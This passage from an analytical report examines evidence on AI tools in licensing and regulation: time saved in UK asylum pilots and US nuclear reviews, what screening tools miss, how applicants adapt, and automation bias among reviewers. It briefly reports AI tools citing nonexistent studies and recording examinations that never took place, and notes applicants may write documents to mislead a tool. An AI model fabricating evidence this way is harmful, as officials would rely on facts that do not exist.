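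## How much time have regulators saved?

Few regulators have published measurements of the time AI saves them. The best figure comes from asylum decisions, which resemble licensing decisions. AI summaries saved asylum officials about 23 minutes per case. Claims that AI saves months, or cuts costs by half or more, are based on officials' statements and on models. Saving time is also of little value without a check on accuracy, and only the asylum pilots compared the quality of decisions made with and without the tool.

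### Minutes saved per case

The clearest count comes from Worcestershire, where an AI agent that checks bus-pass documents processed 7,494 of them in eight months. This measures the agent's workload, and the staff time saved depends on how long a person used to spend on each document. If that was two minutes, the agent did about 250 hours of checking, or nearly seven weeks of one person's work, but if it was 30 seconds, the total falls to about 62 hours. Not all of that time is saved, because staff still oversee every application, although catching a bad photograph early may save them from sending a letter later. The number of documents the agent rejected doesn't measure its accuracy, because it includes any good documents rejected by mistake.

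The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) is a better test because it had comparison groups. Officials who decide asylum claims in the UK read interview transcripts that can run to 50 pages or more. In the first pilot, a language model summarised the transcripts for them. The pilot ran in two eight-week phases in 2024. Sixty officials used the summaries in the first phase and 45 in the second, and 15 worked without them in each phase. The officials logged their own cases, 334 with a summary and 95 without. Those with a summary spent 23 minutes less on the transcript on average, a 32% saving, which implies that it took about 72 minutes without a summary and 49 with one.

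A second pilot tested an assistant that searches the Home Office's policy notes on the countries claimants come from. It saved 37 minutes per case, 12 before the interview and 25 when the official wrote the decision. Finding the right policy saved more time than summarising the evidence. It is probably also the safer use of AI, because the official must still open the full policy note and the assistant does not summarise the claimant's own account.

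The number of extra cases an official can decide depends on how long the rest of each case takes (see the formula given earlier). If a case takes a full working day of seven and a half hours, saving 23 minutes lets an official decide about 5% more cases. Saving a full hour with both tools would allow about 15% more, but the pilots took place in different units, so they don't show whether the two savings can be combined.

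The 23-minute saving also excludes the time technical specialists spent checking the summaries before officials saw them. The specialists removed 9% for being inaccurate or missing information. The Home Office doesn't report how long this checking took. If officials saved 23 minutes on each of the remaining 91 in every 100 summaries, the average saving was about 21 minutes per summary produced. If the specialists spent longer than that on each one, the pilot used more staff time than it saved. They may well have, because checking for omissions requires reading the transcript, which took the comparison group over an hour.

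In routine use the Home Office could drop this check and save the full 23 minutes, but roughly one summary in eleven would then reach an official with a fault that the specialists would have caught. The share would be higher if the later spot checks described by Open Rights Group are representative.

The pilot summaries also lacked references to the transcript, which the designers left out to keep the pilot simple. Some officials said the summaries saved them very little time because they had to search for the passage behind each statement. Only 26 of the 60 officials replied to a survey after the first phase. Of those, 77% felt that the summary helped them to understand the case quickly, but only 42% felt it gave them the right amount of information.

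To see whether decisions got worse, the Home Office ran its usual quality assessment on a sample of them. Reviewers upheld a similar proportion in both groups and traced none of the faults they found to the tool. No other regulator discussed here has reported as much, but the test is weak because the evaluation doesn't give the sample size and specialists had already removed the summaries most likely to cause a bad decision. The result therefore applies to summaries vetted by an expert, which take more staff time to produce than summaries from the tool alone.

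The Home Office also chose units that were available rather than typical, and the times were self-reported, so they may be wrong. It treats the results as indicative and says it would need a larger sample to judge value for money. Even so, by November 2025 all asylum decision-makers had the policy search, and the department planned to roll out the summaries fully in the new year, according to a minister's written answer to Parliament (Norris, 2025, *Asylum*).

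### Months off nuclear reviews

In June 2026 Basia Sall, chief data officer at the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, said that AI was shortening the agency's reviews. The headline of Graham's report put the saving at months. Sall is well placed to know, but also helps to run the programme. The timing makes it hard to read the statement as a measured saving on whole reactor reviews.

In August 2025 the NRC launched its first generative AI tool, a chatbot called SimplifAI that answers staff questions from the agency's own documents (FedScoop, *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests*, 2026). A month after the launch, *NRC's AI Journey* (Flanders and Sall, 2025) still listed the use of AI in acceptance reviews as an activity for 2026. The agency's inventory of AI uses, *How We Are Using AI*, had four entries in January 2026. SimplifAI and Microsoft's Copilot were in use, and the other two,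 which give staff access to a range of commercial models, were still in development or procurement. Sall told FedScoop in March that each entry covered many smaller uses, most of them "still at a pilot stage".

SimplifAI had therefore been running for about ten months when Sall spoke in June. A reactor review scheduled to take 18 months would still have been unfinished, even if it had used SimplifAI from the first day. AI may have shortened the later stages of long reviews, or some of the many smaller jobs (the NRC completed more than 700 licensing actions for operating reactors in 2025). The months saved could also be a forecast for reviews still under way.

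Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025, also gave the NRC a much stronger reason to speed up. *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025) requires the NRC to set fixed deadlines of at most 18 months for a final decision on a new reactor and one year for a decision to keep an existing reactor running. The NRC charges applicants by the hour, and the order enforces the deadlines by capping the fees the agency can recover, so a late review costs it money. The order also reduced the work involved by directing the NRC to shrink its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, to the legal minimum and to limit the panel's licensing reviews to new or noteworthy issues.

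Reactor reviews were finishing early in any case. The NRC's *Licensing Efficiencies*, a web page last updated in December 2025, gives planned and actual times for six finished reviews:

| Review | Planned (months) | Actual (months) | Under resource estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kairos Hermes 1 test reactor | 21 | 18 | 6% |
| Kairos Hermes 2 test reactor | 14 | 10 | 43% |
| Abilene Christian University research reactor | 22 | 21 | 13% |
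| Columbia-class submarine propulsion plant | 14 | 10 | 29% |
| NuScale US460 design | 24 | 22 | 8% |
| TerraPower Kemmerer 1 power reactor | 27 | 18 | 11% |

Together these reviews took 99 months instead of the planned 122, or 19% less, and each finished between one and nine months early. The NRC doesn't credit AI with any of this. It issued the Hermes 1 permit in the 2024 fiscal year, which ended almost a year before SimplifAI launched. Hermes 2 went faster because it was very similar to Hermes 1, and staff could reuse the environmental information. Kemmerer saved the most time. In a year-end press release, the NRC attributes this partly to a streamlined advisory committee review and a more efficient environmental review, and links both to the executive order (NRC, 2025).

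The web page lists AI under work in progress. Staff were piloting the internal chatbot on an application for a new uranium enrichment facility, and using Copilot to look up precedents and compare documents. These are sensible uses of AI, but they make up a small part of a reactor review, in which engineers spend much of their time checking whether a safety analysis is sound.

Even the counted results need some care, because in the same month the NRC put the NuScale review 8% under its resource estimate on the web page and 13% under budget in the press release. In the press release, the NRC also reported much larger cuts of about 40% in schedules and 35% in staff hours for licensing actions at operating reactors. Those are cuts in the agency's estimates of what it will need, so they don't by themselves show that it saved any hours. The agency also reports that 90% of the actions finished ahead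 of schedule, which is encouraging.

In May 2026 the agency was still crediting the order. In NRC (2026), a press release for the order's first anniversary, chairman Ho Nieh called it "the catalyst" for the past year's changes, and the agency announced its fastest licence renewal ever, for the Robinson plant, in under 12 months. Power Magazine's *How Trump’s EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026) attributes some of the faster renewals to the NRC's use of environmental assessments in place of full environmental impact statements. An assessment doesn't come with a public meeting or a comment period on a draft. At the briefing the magazine covered, an NRC official did mention AI, but for sorting public comments on the agency's new rules.

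An applicant whose review took 18 months instead of 27 can't tell how much of the difference came from AI, a deadline, a smaller advisory review or a shorter environmental review. The NRC could find out more easily than most regulators because it bills by the hour and so already records staff time on each application. It could compare the hours spent on similar applications reviewed with and without the AI tools. Measuring accuracy would take more work, since engineers would have to recheck finished reviews for problems that staff had missed. The inventory lists timelier decisions as an expected benefit but gives no figures for hours or errors.

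### A projected saving of 50 to 77%

The largest figures come from a model. *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (Dave, Grabaskas and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Regulatory Context Protocol, a system that would let AI agents working for a nuclear regulator and an applicant question each other directly. The team, from the US national laboratories Argonne and Idaho, estimates that the system would cut the cost of handling the regulator's questions during a reactor design review by 50 to 77% and shorten the review from 42 months to 15.

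The protocol targets formal questions, called requests for additional information. The NRC's review of an earlier NuScale design produced more than 4,000 of them. Staff draft each question, managers approve it, the applicant prepares an answer, and both go on the official record. This typically takes 60 to 90 days. Under the protocol, the regulator's agent would first ask the applicant's agent simple factual questions, and a shared log that neither side can alter would record the exchange. If the answers revealed a real gap, the regulator's agent would draft a formal request. A named person would have to sign cryptographically before any legally binding step, such as issuing that request or releasing the final safety evaluation.

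The researchers tried this on one mock review of software that detects faults in a sodium test loop, and they built the agents for both sides. In one exchange, the regulator's agent asked for some statistical settings and then for evidence that they worked, and had both answers in under two minutes. In another, it asked twice for proof that the software had been properly tested, got unsatisfactory answers, and drafted a formal request for a person to approve. Two minutes is far less than two months, but most of those two months is routing and waiting, so the difference shows little about how many hours of engineering the questions need.

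To estimate those hours, Dave and colleagues had a language model classify 1,236 documents from NRC files on advanced reactors. They then assumed 4,000 formal questions at an average of about 89 staff hours each, counting both organisations, and $250 an hour:

4,000 × 89 × $250 ≈ $89 million

Their middle scenario sorts the questions by difficulty and assumes that AI removes a certain share of the labour on each kind:

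| Difficulty | Share of questions | Staff hours per question | Labour removed with the protocol | Labour removed with separate AI tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 12% | 2 | 95% | 80% |
| Standard | 24% | 12 | 85% | 60% |
| Complex | 57% | 120 | 72% | 40% |
| Novel | 7% | 240 | 55% | 25% |

In the last column, organisations use AI internally but still correspond with each other through people, so the percentages apply only to the work inside each organisation. In the model, the remaining 20% to 50% of the hours, depending on difficulty, are correspondence that internal AI tools can't reduce.

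The middle scenario gives a saving of 68% with the protocol. Because computing costs are negligible, the saving follows almost entirely from how much labour Dave and colleagues assume AI can replace, and it nearly equals the average of those assumed percentages weighted by hours. They say the percentages are their own estimates. They calibrated them against studies of other work, including one in which consultants with AI worked 25% faster and one in which programmers worked 55.8% faster. Both gains are well short of the 72% cut in labour assumed for a complex reactor question. They also cite the NRC's 35% and 40% cuts as reductions already achieved without AI, although the NRC described them as cuts in its estimates.

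The comparison between the protocol and separate tools has a similar problem. In the middle scenario, the cost is $28 million with the protocol and $64 million with separate tools, and the paper attributes the gap to the correspondence between organisations. But the paper's estimates also use a higher percentage for the labour AI removes under the protocol, for every kind of question. If the separate tools' percentages are used for both, the protocol costs about $55 million. So only about $8 million of the $36 million gap comes from automating the correspondence, and the rest comes from the higher percentages. Higher percentages may be reasonable, because an agent that receives properly structured data from the other side can probably do more of the work, but a single mock review can't show that it would do nearly twice as much on complex questions.

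The separate tools are more relevant to regulators that use AI to read applications and leave the decision to an official. The projected saving from these tools is 17 to 38%, a much smaller and more plausible figure.

The paper also relies on a finding that 95% of the documents went ahead without a "blocking issue", such as waiting for data from a vendor, and treats this as the opportunity for automation. But a question can be very hard even without outside delays, and the paper itself classifies 64% of the questions as complex or novel.

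The projected 15 months depends on how quickly people can check the agents' drafts, not on those percentages, which makes it more reliable in one respect. The model assumes that experts check three drafts a day, so the 252 novel questions that can be handled in parallel take 84 days. The review would take almost 18 months if experts checked one and a half drafts a day, and more than 20 if they checked one, which would miss the executive order's deadline. A regulator under pressure would be most tempted to save time on this checking.

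Dave and colleagues didn't measure how often the agents' answers were wrong. They require binding statements to cite their sources because "a signed hallucination is a permanent hallucination", but their cost model leaves out the work that a wrong answer creates later. The model also covers only the labour of answering questions. NuScale spent more than $500 million on its application, and even the most optimistic saving, $68 million, is about 14% of that. These gaps make it hard to accept the paper's last step, which applies the 50 to 77% saving to the cost of all federal paperwork in the United States and arrives at savings of $210 billion to $330 billion a year.

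### A 208-page draft in a day

In March 2026 the US Department of Energy announced that AI had produced part of a reactor licence application in one day, a task that would normally take a team four to six weeks. The announcement's headline presents this as a way to reduce licensing timelines (Department of Energy, 2026). However, the one-day figure covers only the applicant's work of writing the document, which a regulator would then have to read.

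The tool, Gordian, from the company Everstar, rearranged a preliminary safety analysis for a generic gas-cooled reactor, written for the department's own approval process, into the form that the NRC requires. It retrieves passages from source documents and cites them, much like the summary tools described earlier. Nuclear News' *The DOE’s plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026) reports that the 208 pages were a single chapter, chapter 5, and that experts had first written instructions to guide the tool through each step. The one-day figure doesn't appear to include that work. The four to six weeks is the department's account of how long the job usually takes, since no team wrote the same chapter for comparison.

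A subject-matter expert checked the draft's accuracy and found it "consistent with what would be expected of a Revision 0 document", meaning a first version that others will revise. The tool had some trouble distinguishing safety limits from operating ranges. For example, a reactor might normally run at up to 750°C and have a safety limit of 900°C. A draft that gives 900°C as the top of the normal range uses a correct number, probably with a correct citation, but describes a reactor with no safety margin. A reviewer would have to check every such figure in the chapter. The department's office of nuclear energy told Nuclear News that it wants AI to write first drafts so that experts can spend their time refining and reviewing them. That is reasonable for an applicant, provided that the experts review the draft before the application is submitted rather than leaving the review to the NRC.

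The demonstration could help regulators if it leads to better applications. Gordian also identified missing and inconsistent information in its source documents, and an applicant who fixes those problems early spares the regulator a round of questions. The NRC aims to spend under 14,000 staff hours on a licence renewal, assuming a high-quality application and prompt answers. AI could cut both writing time and regulatory review cycles by as much as 50%, according to a National Reactor Innovation Center study cited by the Department of Energy. That figure is also a projection, and the demonstration tested only the writing.

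Faster writing can also leave a regulator with more to do. Suppose an agency receives nine applications a year and can review ten. AI then makes applications faster to write, so the agency receives 13, and helps its staff review 12. Each review takes less staff time, but the agency now falls behind by one application a year. The applications may also get weaker. When a chapter takes a team six weeks to write, a company has good reason to be sure of its design first, and it has less reason when a draft takes a day.

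The NRC has little spare capacity to absorb this. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reports that the agency expects more applications for advanced reactors and has struggled to hire and keep the staff to license them. FedScoop (2026) describes high attrition and growing workloads there. But at a May 2026 hearing of the Senate EPW Committee (2026), which oversees the agency, senators heard that the efficiencies it had been directed to make would let it complete the extra licensing work faster and with fewer staff. If staff leave before anyone has measured those efficiencies, the remaining reviewers will have to make up the time by reading less of each application.

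## What do screening tools miss or get wrong?

Reviewers who read less of each application rely more on the screening tool to find problems. Omissions are harder for them to catch than false statements, because nothing on the page prompts a second look. Language models are also much better at detecting a wrong statement than a missing one.

*LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (Voboril, 2026) reports the test closest to licensing, which used a prototype at Erste Bank in Austria that checks company loan applications against the bank's lending policy. A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, turned the policy's 90 paragraphs into 36 rules and checked 11 real applications against each rule. Staff already knew of 13 policy exceptions in these files (departures from policy that an application must declare). The tool marked 11 of them, or 85%, but with so few cases the true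 detection rate could plausibly be from 58% to 96%.

In one of the two misses, the model identified the exception but marked the rule as met because the application had already mentioned the exception. In the other, the application lacked covenants, which are promises a borrower makes to the lender, such as keeping debt below a certain level. It listed only those from an earlier loan, and the model could not determine which loan they belonged to. The same could happen with a builder's licence renewal that includes last year's insurance certificate but not this year's.

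The tool also found exceptions that staff had overlooked, such as missing collateral. It raised false flags too, but Voboril checked only selected findings with an expert, so nobody knows how many there were. Another 25 of the 396 checks ended in "missing information", mostly because a rule referred to a document that the tool couldn't open. In licensing, an official who trusted that label might ask an applicant for information the regulator already holds.

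### Missing documents and facts

In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested whether 14 language models could identify missing text. They removed about a tenth of the lines from 4,302 documents, which were poems, number sequences and proposed changes to computer code. They then gave each model the original and shortened versions and asked it to list the missing lines, a task that a short conventional program could do perfectly.

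They scored the answers with a measure called F1, which combines precision (the share of listed lines that were really missing) and recall (the share of missing lines that the model listed):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Fu and colleagues removed lines from texts, including poetry and code, and asked models to list the missing lines. If ten lines are missing and a model lists ten, seven of them correct, it scores 70%. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71.2%, and none scored above 40% on code. When Fu and colleagues inserted extra lines instead, the three models they tried scored about 99.5% on poetry and at least 86.2% on code.

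Language models may miss deleted lines because they rely on attention, a mechanism that links each part of a text to other parts, and a deleted line leaves nothing to link to. To test this explanation, researchers put a marker wherever they had deleted a line, and scores rose by 35.7% on average. This suggests that a tool will more easily notice an empty box on a form than a conviction left out of a covering letter. The models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, which is a bad sign for licensing, where a file may lack just one page.

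Later models do much better on part of the benchmark. Benjelloun, Martins Bianco and colleagues (2026), in *Croissant Tasks*, reran it with Claude 4 Sonnet, which scored 99% on poetry and 100% on numbers, but 23% or 45% on code, depending on the prompt. On code, it found over 90% of the missing lines with either prompt, but it listed 13 or 26 lines per document when fewer than four were missing. A completeness check with that fault would generate requests for many documents that applicants had already sent. The software around the model also mattered. The overall scores rose from 59% and 71% in a first run to 92% and 96% after the researchers split the job into smaller batches and repeated some of them.

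Claude 4 Sonnet is a 2025 model, and the website for *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* still lists the original 14 models. Even a perfect score on this benchmark would prove little about licensing, because a regulator has no complete version of an applicant's file to check the submitted one against.

*Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) put science questions to 28 models without the images that the questions referred to. Only 9.2% of the 31,248 answers stated that necessary image evidence was missing. About 21% of the answers were correct anyway, so a right answer isn't proof that a model had the evidence. If a site plan fails to upload, a planning tool may well assess the site anyway, unless a separate check confirms that the plan is there.

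### Accurate summaries that leave something out

In the earlier example of the teaching assistant, the summary was accurate and correctly cited, but it left out a colleague's account of an assault, which is the kind of omission grounding checks can't catch.

A regulator could ask a second AI model whether the summary leaves out anything important. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested this on clinical notes, which summarise a conversation between doctor and patient. They made 500 pairs of notes, each with a correct note and a copy in which one fact was deleted, added or altered. AI judges then scored the notes against the transcript.

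The eight versions of the judge gave the flawed note the lower score in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an addition or alteration, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission (ties count as half, and guessing would give 50%). When the judges saw one note at a time, as they would in practice, none of the eight reliably flagged notes with omissions more often than perfect ones.

Splitting the question up worked better. Fox and colleagues had a model list the facts in the transcript and then check whether each one was in the note. This caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the correct ones. A single prompt that told the model to follow the same procedure, with more room to reason, caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. If 100 out of 1,000 licence summaries left out something important, the first method would, at these rates, catch about 25 of them and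 wrongly flag about 24 good summaries. The second would catch about 37 and wrongly flag about 56. At least 63 incomplete summaries would still reach an official with no warning. The companion study, *One note in three* (2026), therefore still treats finding omissions as mainly a job for human reviewers.

These rates will vary with the model. Most of the judges had no extra room to reason, to keep costs realistic. A Gemini model with one of the plain prompts caught about 20% of omissions with few false flags, but omissions were harder to catch than additions for that model too.

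Checking facts one by one also requires a complete list of facts. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that language models are much better at judging whether an item belongs on a list than at writing the list. When models reviewed lists with planted errors, they detected wrongly included items six to seven times as often as missing ones. If a regulator has one model draft its checklist of required documents and another review it, both could therefore easily miss a document that should be on it.

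Reasoning helps a model write a list when a simple rule defines what belongs on it. With time to reason, GPT-5.1 wrote such lists almost as well as it judged single items. "Every director must send a copy of their passport" is a simple rule, but "evidence of good character" isn't, so staff should probably write that part of the checklist themselves.

### Lost pages and conflicting documents

A screening tool can also miss information that is in the file. Benjelloun and colleagues report that an AI agent extracting details from a 55-page paper missed three settings that all appeared within four sentences on page 30. A later run on the same paper found all three. The researchers think the likely cause was that the details were deep in a long document. This is only one incident, but a screening tool that behaves this way could pass an application on one run and flag it on the next. A regulator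 that tests its tool by running each file once would not discover this.

Contradictions are difficult for a different reason, which is that they appear only when someone compares documents. Suppose a security guard's licence application includes an employment history with a full-time job in Leeds throughout 2023 and a police certificate from Spain that covers residence there in the same year. The history has no gaps and the certificate is valid, so each document meets its own requirement. A file of 20 documents has 190 possible pairs (20 × 19 / 2), and a tool that works through a list of requirements will make only the comparisons the list includes. The Erste Bank tool's trouble with the old covenants is a related error, but one case can't show how common such errors are.

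### Invented statements and forged documents

Fox and colleagues report that two of three commercial note-writing tools recorded a physical examination in notes of telephone consultations, where none could have taken place. A screening tool could make a similar mistake when summarising a taxi driver's renewal application. If a doctor writes that the driver reports no blackouts, the summary might state that an examination found no sign of them. The official would then believe that the driver had passed a medical test that nobody carried out.

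The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medicines with the help of an AI tool called Elsa. According to Wagner, in *FDA's AI Tool Can Now Review Your Submission in Six Minutes*, Elsa has cited studies that do not exist. An official can expose an invented study fairly easily by looking for it, but it is harder to notice that a doubt is missing from a summary. Human writers also leave out doubts. Fox and colleagues found that in clinicians' notes, "i think you've got a little contusion" had become a definite diagnosis.

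Screening tools can miss a forged document even when they read its contents perfectly. If a forger copies a real training certificate and changes the name, text recognition extracts a valid course, a plausible date and the applicant's name, so the file passes every rule based on those fields without being flagged. The evidence of forgery may be in the typeface or seal, which the extracted text leaves out, or only in the issuer's records. Image checks help somewhat, but in the tests by Tan and colleagues described earlier, AI models caught only 44% of fake photographs on average.

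### Requirements that need judgement

Some mistakes happen before the tool receives any application, when somebody decides which requirements software can check. Software can calculate whether a certificate is less than a year old, but deciding whether a care home's safeguarding arrangements are adequate requires judgement. In *Not Self-Decidable*, Rhodes (2026) tested whether language models can tell these two kinds of requirement apart, using 832 conditions from sources including the EU's AI Act and guidance from FINRA, which oversees US brokers.

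Rhodes measured agreement between pairs of models with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was between 0.92 and 0.99 on clear-cut examples but only between 0.20 and 0.50 on the 231 conditions from regulatory texts. GPT-4o classed 41 of these conditions as checkable by software, while Llama 3.1 classed 145 as checkable. The two models gave the same answer for about 53% of the conditions, but chance alone would give about 42%, so their kappa was only 0.20.

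Sending a simple date check to a person or another model wastes time, but leaving software to check a requirement that needs judgement is more serious. If a model classes "discloses all material conflicts of interest" as checkable, the software may pass any application that mentions a conflict. Nobody then judges whether the applicant left out a material one, because the tool sends people only the requirements it classed as needing judgement. On a set of operating rules for an AI agent, the four models made this mistake with 29% to 71% of the conditions that needed judgement, and a newer reasoning model made it with 92%.

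Rhodes suggests that the models went wrong because those rules sound mechanical and name data fields such as "customer_consent_logged". Many licensing checklists are worded similarly. For example, "Safeguarding policy attached" is easy to tick, but a tick doesn't show that the policy is any good.

Accepting only the conditions that all four models class as checkable removes most of these mistakes. On regulatory text, 97% of the accepted conditions really were checkable, but on the agent rules, where the models tended to make the same mistakes, only 83% were. These percentages are approximate because a language model supplied the correct answers for the real rules. Rhodes is mainly concerned with software that has to sort rules as it runs, but a licensing regulator can have its staff sort them once, in advance, which is a good reason not to leave the job to the tool.

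Other researchers have tested AI on the part of a review that needs judgement. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system such as a medical device is safe. An assurance case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to almost 400 other documents. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) turned established review criteria into formal rules, built prompts from them, and had four models review assurance cases from healthcare, the car industry and computing.

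The models detected and described some real weaknesses, and DeepSeek-R1 did best, followed by GPT-4.1. Yu and colleagues rated the reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness, but a review could do well on all three and still miss the flaw an expert would consider fatal. Yu and colleagues want human reviewers to stay involved because the models sometimes made things up and often wrote comments too general to help developers. For example, "provide more evidence for this claim" applies to almost any safety argument. Newer models may well write better reviews, but a regulator would need to know what share of the flaws found by experts the models also find.

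New kinds of problem are even harder to detect. Suppose a genuine clinic starts selling medical certificates without examining anyone. The certificates are real, the checklist has no entry for this, and a classifier has no past cases to learn from. An official might notice that forty drivers from different towns went to the same small clinic, but a tool that checks one file at a time cannot. Published detection rates leave out problems of this kind because testers can only count the ones they know about. Voboril's detection rate of 11 out of 13, for instance, covers exceptions that bank staff had already found.

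### How applicants adapt

Applicants change what they submit once they know that a tool will process it first. The FDA launched its AI tool Elsa in June 2025, and companies that apply to the agency soon began to adjust. In *Drug developers rethink submission strategies amidst FDA's new AI tool*, Tsang quotes Steven Bulera of Charles River Laboratories, which runs animal studies for drug companies. He said that companies that had submitted applications were starting to ask Charles River about "background findings", abnormalities that occur in laboratory animals regardless of the drug. He wondered whether Elsa was flagging results that a human reviewer would accept, and advised that if such questions increased, study directors should explain these findings in their reports in advance.

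Lawyers and software firms give similar advice. Wagner tells companies to make submissions "AI-ready" by using consistent terms and clear cross-references, and by making each conclusion traceable to the underlying data. Most of this would also help a human reader, and it should reduce errors caused by ambiguous wording.

An applicant with something to hide can follow the same advice. A ready-made explanation beside every abnormal result may keep the tool from flagging harmful findings as well as harmless ones. Applicants may also write documents to mislead the tool.

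When applicants adapt to a screening tool, it can appear to improve while missing more problems. In the earlier example of 1,000 renewals, the tool flagged 40 of the 50 files with a real problem and 95 sound ones, so 30% of its flags were correct. If applicants learn what triggers a flag, honest ones might reword their files and avoid 60 of the false flags, while dishonest ones avoid 15 of the correct flags. The tool would then flag 25 files with a problem and 35 sound ones. A regulator that looks only at flagged files would see the share of correct flags rise to 42% and staff open less than half as many files, but it would not see the number of misses rise from 10 to 25.

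Accuracy can also change when the regulator switches a tool's underlying model. Wagner reports that Elsa moved to a different model in March 2026. Error rates measured before such a change may no longer apply, even if applicants write as they did before.

### Which applicants face more errors

A clean PDF of a certificate is easier for a screening tool to read than a photo of a creased paper copy. Poor text recognition can split words, turning "international" into "int er nation al". In *The Text Uncanny Valley*, Tong, Xu and colleagues (2026) imitated this by inserting spaces into commercial contracts, then asked models to find deleted lines. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 all got worse as the damage increased, though GPT-5.2 was the least affected, and they partly recovered only when spaces separated nearly every letter. Moderate damage, which Tong and colleagues consider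 typical of scanned text, did the most harm.

The experiment tested only added spaces, while real scans also contain wrong and missing letters. It is still good evidence that the condition of a paper application, which is irrelevant to whether somebody deserves a licence, can affect what a tool detects.

Applicants who trained abroad may have several of these disadvantages at once. Their files are more likely to include translations and older paper records. Their certificates may have titles that aren't on the checklist, and a classifier may have been trained on few similar files. None of the regulators discussed here has published error rates by type of applicant, so the size of the effect is unknown.

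An overall error rate could easily hide a large difference between groups. Suppose a board receives 900 sound applications from people who trained locally and wrongly flags 5% of them, or 45. It also receives 100 sound applications from people who trained abroad and wrongly flags 30. The overall false flag rate is 7.5%, which may seem acceptable, but the applicants who trained abroad are six times as likely to face extra questions and delay. Missed problems are harder to compare. If only five applicants who trained abroad have a real problem each year, the board would need many years of cases to tell whether the tool misses problems more often in that group.

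## Do human reviewers catch the tool's mistakes?

A screening tool's errors do little harm if an official catches them before the final decision. Automation bias covers two ways an official can fail to catch them. If the tool wrongly flags a taxi driver's medical certificate as expired, an official who accepts the flag without checking the date makes what psychologists call an error of commission. If the tool fails to flag a clinic's letter on page 41 telling the driver not to drive, an official who therefore never reads the letter makes an error of omission.

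When screening decides which files staff check, missed problems matter more than false flags. In the earlier example of 1,000 renewals, all 95 false flags reach a person who can dismiss them, but to find any of the 10 misses, an official has to search files that the tool has in effect cleared. Most experiments with people in comparable jobs test whether they follow a wrong suggestion, not whether they catch an omission, probably because researchers can easily plant a wrong suggestion and record who follows it.

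### Caseworkers who received wrong advice

Benefits staff do some of the work closest to licensing, since they apply detailed rules to people's circumstances. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles. These caseworkers help people apply for food stamps but don't decide the applications. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the rules. A control group of 31 worked alone, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers set the suggestions in advance, so they knew which were wrong, and varied the share of correct ones from 53% to 100%.

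The suggestions helped on average, raising the caseworkers' accuracy from 49% to 70%. To isolate the effect of a bad suggestion, Gosciak and colleagues looked at the 35 questions that some caseworkers had seen with a wrong one:

| Questions | Accuracy with no suggestion | With a correct suggestion | With a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| Medium (11) | 54% | 79% | 22% |
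| Hard (20) | 22% | 68% | 13% |

Most caseworkers could answer the easy questions (first row) without help but, worryingly, most got them wrong when the chatbot suggested a wrong answer. The figures for easy questions are rough because there were only four, but wrong suggestions lowered accuracy at every level of difficulty.

The table also implies how accurate a tool must be to help. On an easy question, a correct suggestion adds about 10 percentage points and a wrong one subtracts about 45, so the caseworker gains only if more than about 81% of suggestions are correct. On a hard question, the threshold is about 17%. An official who decides the same kind of licence every day presumably finds most of the questions easy, and so has less to gain from the tool and more to lose. Current models are at best slightly above the 81% threshold. On Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench*, a different set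 of food-stamp questions, the leading model scored about 77%.

Caseworkers couldn't tell which chatbots were less accurate, so they didn't know which to rely on less. The correlation between how accurate they thought their chatbot was and its actual accuracy was 0.04, which is practically zero. They reported following about 70% of suggestions, and this didn't vary significantly with the chatbot's quality. They also didn't take extra time to check, spending a median of 37 seconds per question compared with 38 for the control group.

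The experiment probably overstates the danger for a conscientious official, because Gosciak and colleagues asked the caseworkers not to look anything up. An official can consult the file and the rules, but trusting a tool makes checking them seem less necessary. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), an experiment on how people check chatbot answers, people who trusted chatbots more were more accurate when the chatbot's answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

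Training doesn't reliably prevent this either. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Some could consult a language model whose advice contained serious planted errors in three of six cases, and they reasoned less accurately than those whose model gave unaltered advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the harm, but it didn't remove it.

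### Recommendations about people

Some licensing decisions depend on whether a person is suitable, and reviewers bring their own prejudices to these decisions. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose between two applicants for a job or a loan 12 times. The applicants were real people who had earlier done an arithmetic task or played a lending game, and the professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

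About a third of the professionals decided without AI recommendations. Another third received them from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one. Without AI advice, they somewhat favoured women. They favoured neither sex when advised by the fair AI, but favoured men when advised by the discriminatory one, despite the warning. They didn't follow either AI closely. Even when an AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the AI's advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion,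 a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

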